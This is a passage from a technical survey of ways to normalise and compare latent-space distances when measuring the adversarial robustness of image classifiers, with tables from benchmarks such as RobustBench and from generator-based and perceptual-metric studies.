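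Dividing by the spread corrects only for uniform scaling. Suppose the coordinates in the earlier three-class example vary independently, with variances of 4, 4 and 1. The spread is 3, and the original image's normalised latent margin is 1.41/3 = 0.47. Multiplying the third coordinate by 10 raises the spread to 10.4 and lowers the normalised margin to 0.14, even though the head does not use that coordinate. The normalised flip distance rises from 1.51 to 3.85 because the attack moves the embedding mostly along the third coordinate.

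### The galaxy distances relative to noise

Ćiprijanović and colleagues report how far extra noise moved the embeddings of the galaxies they attacked, but not the distances between class means or the spread of the embeddings. Dividing flip distance by noise displacement cancels any uniform stretch of the latent space.

| Network | Training | Mean flip distance ÷ mean noise displacement | Same ratio from medians |
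|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| ResNet18 | Domain adaptation | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| ConvNet | Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ConvNet | Domain adaptation | 0.49 | 0.52 |

On this scale, the improvement from domain adaptation shrinks from 2.3-fold to about 1.5-fold in ResNet18, and from 1.3-fold to about 1.07-fold in ConvNet. If the published standard errors are independent, the two smaller factors are uncertain by about 0.13 and 0.08 respectively. ConvNet's gain could therefore easily be due to chance, while ResNet18's probably isn't, at least when considering only variation between images. The medians give factors of 1.53 for ResNet18 and 1.17 for ConvNet.

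These ratios don't appear in the study. Each is one published average divided by another, which isn't the same as averaging the ratios of individual galaxies.

The distance between a galaxy's noisy and clean embeddings isn't a neutral divisor either, because domain adaptation trained the networks on noisy images to move those images' embeddings. If it had brought each noisy embedding close to its clean version, the ratio would have risen even if the flip distance stayed the same. The spread of the clean embeddings would be a better divisor.

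### Dividing by an image's own distance from the mean

The divisor can also vary from image to image, as it does in Liu and Qin's detector of unfamiliar inputs. They noticed that embeddings far from the mean of the training embeddings, $\mu$, also tend to be far from the decision boundaries. An unfamiliar image far from the mean can therefore be as far from the boundaries as a familiar image near it. To compare images fairly, they divide each boundary distance by the distance from the mean, then average over the $K-1$ classes that the network didn't choose:

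$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq i} \frac{d(z,c)}{\|z-\mu\|}$$

A low score marks an image as unfamiliar.

In their theoretical analysis, Liu and Qin assume that every boundary passes through $\mu$. The distance to a boundary is then $\|z-\mu\|$ times the cosine of the angle between $z-\mu$ and the line perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing by $\|z-\mu\|$ leaves only the cosine, so the score depends on the embedding's direction from the mean and not on its distance from the mean.

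Liu and Qin tested the detector on two networks, using four collections of unfamiliar images for each. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. On the CIFAR-10 network, they compared the result with six other detectors. The table includes two that they tested on both networks. One uses the network's highest class probability, and the other uses the distance to nearby training embeddings.

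| Detector | Unfamiliar images passed, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Unfamiliar images passed, ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 60.8% | 67.0% |
| Nearest training embeddings | 33.7% | 54.0% |
| Liu and Qin's score | 31.1% | 51.2% |

The advantage of Liu and Qin's detector did not extend to pictures of textures. For the ImageNet network, it accepted 37.5% of these unfamiliar images as familiar, while the nearest-neighbour detector accepted only 11.8%.

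Dividing by the distance from the mean improved detection only moderately. On ImageNet, a random familiar image scored higher than a random unfamiliar one 86.5% of the time without the division and 89.3% with it. The distance from the mean alone was barely better than chance, at 51.8%. Detection was worst when Liu and Qin used only the nearest boundary, the one that defines the latent margin.

Uniform scaling doesn't affect the score, so scores could in principle be compared across networks. But these tests compare familiar with unfamiliar images in the same network, and are weak evidence of how well an image withstands perturbation.

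### Unit-length embeddings

Dividing each embedding by its own length puts all of them on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between two points on the sphere depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

Normalising each embedding to unit length removes uniform scaling and any differences in length between images. It also loses information, since length can reflect how strongly an image shows a feature. If the classification head has bias terms, it may give the normalised embedding a different label, and the latent margin then no longer describes the original classifier.

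Angles also depend on where the origin is. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are at right angles. Adding $(10,10)$ to both gives $(11,10)$ and $(10,11)$, which are only about 5° apart, although the distance between them is still 1.41. Changing the head's biases can cancel out this shift, so it needn't affect any label. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, list this as a weakness of cosine similarity. They add that a slight movement can completely change the direction of an embedding that is close to the origin.

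### Whitening

Whitening rescales an embedding so that it varies equally in every direction. Distance in the whitened space is called Mahalanobis distance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, a displacement $\eta$ has a Mahalanobis length of

$$\sqrt{\eta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\eta}.$$

An invertible linear change $A$ turns $\eta$ into $A\eta$ and $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^\top$. The length stays the same, because

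$$(A\eta)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(A\eta) = \eta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\eta.$$

The next table shows the flip distance in the three-class example under three normalisations, again with variances of 4, 4 and 1. Every row describes the same classifier under the same attack.

| Change to the embedding | Flip distance | Divided by spread | Unit-length embeddings | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.53 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
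| All coordinates × 10 | 45.3 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| Second coordinate × 10 | 15.6 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 4.14 |
| Third coordinate × 10 | 40.1 | 3.85 | 0.12 | 4.14 |

All three methods correct for uniform scaling, but only whitening also corrects for unequal scaling. Stretching the third coordinate increases the flip distance relative to the spread but decreases it on the unit sphere, so two reasonable normalisations can show changes in opposite directions.

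Whitening turns the latent margin into a familiar quantity. The distance to the boundary with class $c$ becomes

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{(w_i-w_c)^\top\Sigma\,(w_i-w_c)}},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two logits. The denominator is the standard deviation of that gap over all the images. One can therefore calculate the whitened margin from the logits alone, and multiplying every logit by 4 doesn't change it.

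Whitening is the most thorough correction for scale so far, but it can't distinguish a fragile network from a robust one under neural collapse. With ten equally common classes, perfect collapse gives every training image a whitened margin of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, however robust the network is.

Whitening creates a further problem for flip distance because it magnifies directions in which the embedding varies little, whether or not the head uses them. In the example, the coordinate that the head ignores contributes 16 of the squared whitened distance of 17.1.

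Whitened distances also grow with dimension. The average squared distance between two random images is $2d$, where $d$ is the number of directions in which the embedding varies. Dividing whitened distances by $\sqrt{d}$ corrects for this, though the same division can mislead with raw embeddings.

Estimating $\Sigma$ takes many images. The embeddings of the 136 galaxies used for ResNet18's flip distances span at most 135 directions around their mean, so a 256-dimensional covariance matrix calculated from them has no inverse. Whitening only the directions they span would usually make all pairs of galaxies equally far apart, so the distances would carry no information. Klabunde and colleagues report a related objection to measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. When there are more dimensions than images, all full-rank embeddings are equivalent under such a measure.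 The galaxy study's training set, with about 24,600 images, would be large enough to avoid this problem.

Mahalanobis distance has a mixed record. One detector in Liu and Qin's comparison uses it to measure how far an image is from the training data. For the same CIFAR-10 network, the detector wrongly accepted 7.6% of the unfamiliar images in one collection and 85.9% in another.

### Counting neighbours

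Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, replace distances with counts. For each adversarial example, they find the nearest training embeddings from the correct and predicted classes, and record the share that belongs to the correct class. This share is between 0 and 1 whatever the network, layer or dimension. Scaling all dimensions equally doesn't affect it, but scaling them unequally can change which embeddings are nearest.

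The tests used three small networks, two trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, almost all of an attacked image's neighbours in the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network came from the wrong class. After attacks that minimise the L1 or L2 norm, most neighbours often still came from the correct class, even near the end of the network. An attack can therefore change an image's predicted label while leaving its embedding among those of its original class.

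Part of this difference comes from the size of each attack's perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the PGD perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for the CW attack. A neighbour count doesn't depend on the units of the embedding, but it still depends on how far the attack overshoots, so a comparison between networks would still need equivalent attacks.

Pócoš and colleagues also tried converting latent positions into pixels. They find the weighted average of nearby training embeddings that best approximates an adversarial example's embedding. They then average the corresponding training images with the same weights and measure how far this blend is from the images of each class. Because all the distances are in pixel space, they can be compared between layers of different sizes. But the blend is only a stand-in for the attacked image, and the network never processes it.

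### Why rotating one embedding onto another is not enough

Alignment starts with the embeddings of the same $N$ images in two networks, A and B. Subtract each network's mean embedding and stack the results as the rows of two matrices, $X$ for A and $Y$ for B. The Procrustes distance is

$$\min_{Q}\|X - YQ\|,$$

where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the dimensions differ, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, suggest padding the smaller embedding with zeros or using principal component analysis, which can reduce an embedding to its directions of greatest variance. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an equivalent formula that works for unequal dimensions without either step.

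Aligning two embeddings by rotation doesn't make their flip distances comparable, because a rotation doesn't change any distance within an embedding. If the flip distance is 3 in network A and 6 in network B, rotating B's embedding onto A's leaves the distances at 3 and 6. If B's embedding is twice as large as A's, it will still be twice as large after the best possible rotation.

Before rotating, Khosla and Williams also put the distances on a common scale by dividing each matrix by its overall size, $\|X\|$ or $\|Y\|$. For centred embeddings, $\|X\|$ is the overall spread multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, so this step is the same as Jiang and colleagues' normalisation apart from the factor of $\sqrt{N}$. The rotation does not change the flip distances.

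When two layers have the same number of neurons, one can also match individual neurons by reordering B's to fit A's as closely as possible. Reordering coordinates doesn't change any distance either. Khosla and Williams extend this matching to layers of different sizes by letting a neuron in one network partially match several in the other. Their result measures how similar the two sets of neurons are, but it doesn't convert distances from one network's units to the other's.

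### What a general linear map changes

A general linear map can change lengths. To use one, we fit a matrix $M$ that makes $YM$ as close as possible to $X$, then apply $M$ to the displacements in network B. If B is a rescaled copy of A, $M$ undoes the rescaling, so an attack that moves an image by 3 units in A also moves it by 3 units in B after conversion.

However, the converted distances are in A's units, and A's scale is as arbitrary as B's. Stretching one of A's coordinates by a factor of 10 also stretches the converted distances along it. If the attack on B moves the embedding further along that coordinate than the attack on A does, the stretch can change which distance is larger.

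The choice of reference network can also determine which network seems to have the longer flip distance. Suppose a single coordinate's values in A and B have a correlation of 0.8 over the shared images, and an attack moves it by 3 standard deviations in each network. With A as the reference, the best linear prediction of A's coordinate from B's turns 3 standard deviations in B into $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ in A, so A's flip distance seems longer. With B as the reference, B's seems longer. Williams and colleagues object to linear regression as a measure of similarity on related grounds, since its score changes when the two networks swap roles.

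A linear map also needs plenty of data. With 136 galaxies and 256 dimensions, it could match almost any embedding to any other perfectly, even one made of random numbers. A map fitted to unaltered images may not hold for attacked ones, whose embeddings can lie in regions the unaltered images didn't cover.

### Shared anchors and neighbour graphs

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each image by its similarity to a fixed set of other images, called anchors. If $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ are the anchors' embeddings and $s$ is a measure of similarity, an image with embedding $z$ gets the relative representation

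$$r(z) = \big(s(z,a_1),\, \ldots,\, s(z,a_m)\big).$$

Moschella and colleagues represent each image by its cosine similarity to each of a set of anchor images. With 300 anchors, every image gets 300 numbers in every network, whatever the dimension of the network's embedding. Rotating or uniformly scaling the embedding doesn't change these numbers, but shifting it or scaling its dimensions unequally can. A study could measure flip distance between these relative representations, although the distance would include the same movement several times if several anchors were similar.

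Svendsen and colleagues replace the cosine with a whitened inner product,

$$s(z,a) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

Shifting the embeddings or applying an invertible linear map to them does not change the measure, provided that $\Sigma$ is the plain covariance matrix, with no adjustment to make it easier to invert. The method also replaces randomly chosen anchors with weighted averages of many images, learned either from several networks together or from each network's own geometry.

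They tested how well the representations agree by training a classifier on one network's relative representations and applying it to another's. In one test, which used a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, a classifier trained on ViT-B, a transformer, was applied to RexNet, a convolutional network. With random anchors and cosine similarity, it got an F1 score of 53.1 out of 100 (F1 accounts for both missed and false labels). The new method raised the score to 78.3, close to the 81.6 of a classifier trained on RexNet's own embeddings. Because the new method changed both the anchors and the similarity measure, the comparison doesn't show how much whitening contributed.

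Such results show that different networks arrange unaltered images in similar ways. The experiments didn't include attacks, and two networks that arrange unaltered images very similarly could still respond very differently to an attack.

*Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) compares networks' embeddings through the patterns that images form with their neighbours. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) also presents this method. The method links each image's embedding to its nearest neighbours, which gives one graph per network. It then uses the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian matrix to find the patterns that vary most smoothly over each graph, and fits a small matrix that translates one network's patterns into the other's. This small matrix can be used to score how similar the two networks' embeddings are, find matching points or transfer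 information between the networks. But it relates functions over whole sets of images, so it doesn't directly measure how far an attack moves one image's embedding.

### What each method removes

The table leaves out rotation where a method uses only distances or angles, since rotation affects neither.

| Method | What it computes | Differences it removes | Differences that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
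| Class-mean distance | Distance ÷ average distance between class means | Uniform scaling | Unequal scaling |
| Overall spread | Distance ÷ square root of total variance | Uniform scaling | Unequal scaling |
| Distance from the mean | Boundary distance ÷ the image's distance from the training mean | Uniform scaling, shifts | Unequal scaling |
| Unit length or cosine | Angle between embeddings | Uniform scaling, length of each embedding | Unequal scaling, shifts |
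| Whitening | Distance after equalising the variance in all directions | Any invertible linear change, shifts | Nonlinear differences, growth with dimension |
| Neighbour counts | Share of nearest neighbours in the correct class | Uniform scaling, shifts, units | Unequal scaling |
| Procrustes rotation | Best match by rotation or reflection | Rotation, reflection | All differences in scale |
| General linear map | Best linear prediction of one embedding from another | Scale of the mapped network | Scale of the reference network |
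| Relative representations with cosine | Similarity to shared anchors | Rotation, uniform scaling, unequal dimensions | Unequal scaling, shifts |
| Latent functional maps | Relation between patterns on two neighbour graphs | Choice of coordinates, unequal dimensions | Differences in which images are neighbours |

### Whether normalised distances track robustness

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, built a normalised distance into training itself. They trained a network one hidden layer at a time, with a loss that included the term

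$$\left|\frac{d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}} - \alpha\right|.$$

Both distances are squared Euclidean distances between the layer's outputs, one for images of different classes and the other for images of the same class. The target $\alpha$ is slightly above 1. A second term in the loss rewards correct classification.

The experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, tested on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. These networks were about as accurate as conventionally trained ones, but their accuracy fell more slowly under FGSM and random noise, particularly when the label came from the deeper layers.

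This suggests that controlling relative distances can make a network more robust, but it doesn't establish that the ratio measures robustness. Training layer by layer, with fixed random weights for reading out the class, could also have contributed to the robustness. Attacks stronger than FGSM might have narrowed the gap. The main plots compare robustness with accuracy on clean images, not with the distance ratio.

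An ImageNet study by Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, allows a rough comparison across architectures. They made 500,000 adversarial images by attacking AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. For each adversarial image, they measured the average distance from its representation to those of real images in its original class, and divided this by the average distance between those real images. A ratio of 1 means the attacked image is no further from its class than a typical member. They then retrained the networks to resist attacks.

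| Network | Training | Distance ratio | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 1.07 | 9.0% |
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 1.26 | 15.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 1.34 | 4.4% |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 0.98 | 21.2% |
| VGG-16 | Adversarial | 0.99 | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.98 | 20.7% |

The FGSM attack changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. Within each architecture, adversarial training lowered the ratio and raised the accuracy. Across architectures, the ratio predicted accuracy poorly. VGG-16 was the most accurate under FGSM both before and after retraining, but it never had the lowest ratio. The three retrained networks had almost identical ratios despite large differences in accuracy.

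Even the improvement within each architecture is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Dong and colleagues' training loss penalised the distance between the representations of an image and its attacked version, so the ratio was likely to fall whether or not the networks became more robust. They made the adversarial images by attacking the original networks, so the images were an easier test for the retrained networks, and the accuracies in the table come from a different attack. They also measured distances in the last convolutional layer, which comes before the embedding in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

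Two embeddings that a similarity measure treats as identical can still differ in other ways. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, tests whether two halves of an embedding's coordinates give the same arrangement of images. The method splits the coordinates at random, ranks all pairs of images by cosine distance in each half, and correlates the two rankings. Raju calls the average correlation over 30 splits geometric stability, which is unrelated to how well a network withstands changes to its inputs.

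Raju compared stability with CKA, a standard similarity score. In 1,278 cases where an embedding was changed, for example by adding noise, embeddings that stayed more similar to the original also tended to be more stable (correlation +0.75). In 948 cases where the embedding was compressed with principal component analysis, the correlation was −0.47. Rotating one embedding to align its axes with its directions of greatest variance lowered its stability from 0.903 to almost zero, while its CKA with the original stayed at 1, the maximum.

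## Measures that do not depend on each network's own embedding

All the normalised distances so far are based on a network's own embedding. Researchers can instead measure robustness in a space that all the networks share, such as the pixels of the image, the latent space of a single image generator, or the features of one fixed reference network. They can also limit how far a network can stretch distances, or describe what the network computes without using its embedding.

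### Searching for the smallest change to the image

The simplest shared unit is the pixel value. Ćiprijanović and colleagues' two galaxy networks, ConvNet and ResNet18, classify the same images, so an input margin of 0.5 in the L2 norm is the same amount of pixel change for both. Rescaling either network's embedding doesn't change the margin.

A minimum-perturbation attack estimates the input margin of one image. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, built a simple one from the multi-step attack PGD. The search starts with a large limit on the size of the perturbation. When PGD finds a perturbation that changes the label, that perturbation's size becomes the new limit, and PGD restarts from a random point within it, with proportionally smaller steps. They ran PGD 15 times per image, with up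 to 50 steps per run.

If successive runs change the label with perturbations of length 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, and the remaining runs fail, the estimate is 0.55. This is an upper bound on the input margin, because the failed runs don't rule out a shorter perturbation that changes the label.

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. *AttackBench* compares 20 gradient-based attacks, each limited to the same number of queries to the network. It pools their results to find the smallest successful perturbation for each image, then scores each attack by how close it comes to this best known value, which may still be larger than the true minimum.

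### Robust accuracy on RobustBench

Many networks are easier to compare by fixing the perturbation size and counting the images each network still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, does this with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one is FAB, and the fourth, Square, needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

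Because new defences can be tuned to defeat AutoAttack, RobustBench also accepts results from stronger or specially designed attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For some CIFAR-10 models, RobustBench lists a large difference between the two figures:

| Model | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
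| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| DenseNet-121 with k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, suppresses small deviations of the network's features from their mean. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to improve the best network by 1.6 percentage points. Under a stronger attack, which used a smoother approximation of the operation to calculate gradients, the modified network was slightly worse than the original.

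A proof of robustness gives a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, and its accuracy under attack gives an upper bound. The two can be close. One small network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But this network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

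The leaderboard has changed little recently. Its newest model dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same leading networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the leaderboard. The next table gives the top result for each combination of dataset and perturbation limit. The CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench, and the L2 and ImageNet rows from Bunzel.

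| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, L-infinity | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, L2 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, L-infinity | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, L-infinity | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The L2 and ImageNet figures may be too high, because they come from AutoAttack alone and both networks use MeanSparse. Even so, progress since 2018 has been large. The best-known early adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but 0.0% under attack.

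Robust networks usually have lower ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The average drop in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 for ImageNet and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody has published the ordinary accuracy of the same one.

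Robust accuracy can be used to rank networks even when their latent distances are uninformative. Ngnawé and colleagues found two models in which logit margins were a poor guide to input margins. One of them, XU80, ranks 18th by robust accuracy among the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. But a ranking holds only for the norm and perturbation size used in the test. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, because results in one norm can hide failures in another.

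The main drawback is computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that generating a single adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the network. Its experiments used only a quarter of the test images to save time, and the resulting accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard.

### Distance in a generator's latent space

Pixel distance is a poor guide to how much a picture's content has changed. An alternative is to measure the change in a generative model's latent code, the list of random numbers $z$ that its generator $g$ turns into an image $g(z)$. Small changes to the code typically change features such as lighting or the shape of an object.

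Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, define the robustness of a classifier $f$ in this space as the length of the smallest change to the code that changes the label:

$$r_Z(z) = \min\{\|r\|_2 : f(g(z+r)) \neq f(g(z))\}$$

(Alhussein Fawzi also co-wrote the 2016 study of random noise.)

A generator turns a latent code into an image, and the classifier then computes its embedding from that image. The classifier plays no part in producing the code, so rescaling its embedding can't change $r_Z$. If every classifier is tested with the same generator, all the distances are in the same units. Every code also produces an image, so the problem of unreachable points in a classifier's latent space doesn't arise.

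The units still depend on the generator. Syrota and colleagues found that retraining a generative model from a different random seed changed its Euclidean distances, so results from two generators can't be compared directly.

### A limit that applies to every classifier

Fawzi and colleagues proved that no classifier can be very robust by this measure. They assume that each of the code's $d$ numbers is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A typical code is then about $\sqrt{d}$ long.

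The proof starts with the codes whose images do not belong to class $i$. Write their total probability as $\Phi(a_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Now add every code within a distance $\eta$ of this set. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the enlarged set has a probability of at least $\Phi(a_i + \eta)$. The added codes all belong to class $i$ and are within $\eta$ of a different label. Adding up these codes over all $K$ classes gives

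$$P(r_Z \le \eta) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\Phi(a_i+\eta) - \Phi(a_i)\right].$$

With two equally common classes, $a_i = 0$, and at $\eta = 1$ the right-hand side is 0.68, so at least 68% of codes are within a distance of 1 of the boundary, whatever the classifier. With ten equally common classes, at least 89% are within that distance of a boundary. For comparison, a typical code has a length of about 10 in a generator with 100-number codes.

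For two classes, a flat boundary in the generator's latent space reaches this limit exactly. Boundaries that divide the space into many separate regions leave more codes close to codes with a different label.

Extending the result from codes to images also requires knowing how much $g$ can stretch distances. Fawzi and colleagues estimated this for a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the theoretical limits with three classifiers. The table gives the perturbation size large enough to change the label of a quarter of the generated images, as a percentage of the typical length of a code or an image.

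| Measure | Theoretical limit | VGG | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | – | 5.5% | 3.9% | 16.0% |
| Change to the code | 1.6% | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| Change to the image, staying among images the generator can produce | 10% | 0.48% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| Any change to the image | 10% | 0.023% | 0.020% | 0.20% |

Adversarial training made the Wide ResNet ten times as robust to arbitrary changes in the image, but only 1.2 times as robust to changes in the code. A study that measured only the latter would miss most of the improvement.

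The two kinds of robustness are nevertheless linked. Fawzi and colleagues describe a way to modify any classifier so that its robustness to arbitrary changes is at least half its robustness to changes among generated images. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, and labels that image instead. Suppose a perturbation of length $r$ moves a generated image $x$ to $x'$. Since $x$ is itself a generated image, the generated image nearest to $x'$ is at most $r$ from $x'$, and therefore at most $2r$ from $x$. If the label has changed, $r$ must be at least half the distance from $x$ to the nearest generated image with a different label. The modified classifier has to search through the generator's images for every input.

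### Robustness to changes in the code follows accuracy

Buzhinsky and colleagues turned this idea into a set of measures for real images. They trained a separate generative model for each class, found the code that best reproduces a photograph, and used PGD to search for a small change to the code that makes the classifier mislabel the decoded image. Before the search, they moved it slightly towards the origin, because adding a perturbation would otherwise tend to make the code unusually long. They divided the perturbation's length by the square root of the number of dimensions. On this scale, a typical code has a length of about 1.

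The experiments tested five small classifiers on each of three tasks. One task was classifying photographs of faces from the CelebA collection as female or male, with each photograph represented by a code of 511 numbers. The two robust classifiers were trained on images with visible random noise, which takes less computation than adversarial training. The table gives the average size of the smallest perturbations that PGD found in the image and in the code.

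| Training | Accuracy on unaltered faces | Change to the image (scaled L2) | Change to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch only | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0801 |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 |
| Flipped, cropped or similarly varied images | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0914 |
| Noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 |
| Noisy and varied images | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0828 |

Training on noisy images made the smallest successful change to the image about 3.5 times as large as after ordinary training, but made the smallest successful change to the code slightly shorter. Ranking the classifiers by their robustness to changes in the code gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that the last two are swapped. Robustness to changes in the code had a similar association with accuracy on photographs of bedrooms and churches. On handwritten digits, however, robustness to changes in the image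 and in the code rose together.

Part of the association is built into the measure, because an image the classifier already gets wrong needs no perturbation. But the error rates on faces differ by less than 3 percentage points, while the average distances differ by up to 18%, so misclassified images can explain only a small part of the association. Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest that accuracy measures how often a classifier fails on randomly chosen natural images, while their measure reflects how well it handles the least favourable natural images nearby. They call this explanation speculative.

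On the faces and the scenes, the smallest successful change to the latent code changed the pixels more for the conventionally robust classifiers than for the others. The same distance in the generator's latent space can therefore represent visibly different amounts of change in the image.

This approach requires a good generator for the images, and flaws in the generator can look like flaws in the classifier. With the smaller of the two shifts towards the origin, about half of the altered faces contained visual artefacts. The search is also an attack, so the distances it finds are upper bounds. The evidence that this measure follows accuracy is suggestive but limited, because it comes from five classifiers per task, each with about 300,000 parameters.

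### Distance in a fixed reference network

A perceptual metric uses a trained network to measure how different two images look. If the same reference network measures the perturbations for every classifier under test, the distances do not depend on the classifiers' own embeddings. A classifier's score would be the smallest perceptual distance at which its predicted label changes.

The best-known metric of this kind is LPIPS, which comes from the 2018 paper on deep features as a perceptual metric. It passes both images through a reference network and records the features at each position in several layers. At every position, it scales the list of features to length 1, so that strong and weak responses count equally. It then takes the squared differences, weights them to match human judgements of similarity, averages them over positions and adds up the layers:

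$$d(x,x') = \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{P_\ell}\sum_{p}\left\|w_\ell \odot \left(\hat{y}_{\ell p}-\hat{y}'_{\ell p}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{\ell p}$ is the scaled list of features at position $p$ of layer $\ell$, $P_\ell$ is the number of positions in that layer, $w_\ell$ is the list of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

DreamSim, a later metric, combines the embeddings of several large image models. Its developers tuned it on human judgements about which of two pictures looks more like a third. It gives more weight to layout and content than LPIPS does, which mainly compares local patches. Either metric needs only one extra pass through the reference network per image, but finding the smallest perceptual distance still requires an attack on each classifier.

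However, the reference network may itself be fragile. An attack like that of Sabour and colleagues, which gives an image nearly the same embedding as an unrelated picture, can make the measured distance between two images very large even though they look the same.

Measuring distance with a reference network can reverse a comparison between classifiers, because the reference network can be fooled too. Suppose an invisible perturbation fools both classifier A and the reference network, which measures the change as 5. Classifier B fails only after a visible change, which the reference network measures as 4. By this metric, A looks more robust than B. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one network often fool another, so the example is realistic.

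LipSim, published in 2023, addresses the problem by using a reference network that is trained to imitate DreamSim and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A pixel perturbation of length 0.1 then moves the network's output by at most 0.1 in Euclidean distance, so an invisible perturbation can no longer produce a huge perceptual distance.

The same property can guarantee that a small change to an image does not alter which of two other pictures the metric places closer to it. Suppose the metric puts image $x$ at a distance of 2 from one picture and 3 from the other. Changing $x$ by $\delta$ changes each distance by at most $\|\delta\|$, so the gap of 1 shrinks by at most $2\|\delta\|$. No change shorter than 0.5 can therefore reverse the order. Restricting the network in this way makes the metric agree somewhat less with people's judgements of unaltered images.

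A provably robust metric still has arbitrary features and weights. The same metric measures every classifier, so the comparison is consistent, but a different reference network could produce a different ranking.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

The same restriction can apply to the classifier itself. Dividing the latent margin by the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant gives a guaranteed input margin, but for ordinary networks that constant is usually unknown. Some networks avoid this problem by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the most it can stretch a vector. Others allow only orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so a network built from these layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

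The guarantee then follows from the logits. Let $i$ be the predicted class, $c$ any other class and $m$ the logit margin. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logit of $i$ by $a$ and that of $c$ by $b$. If the map from the image to this pair of logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \le \|\delta\|_2.$$

The gap between the two logits changes by $|a-b|$, which is never more than $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\delta\|_2$. It starts at $m$ or more, so no other class can overtake $i$ unless

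$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

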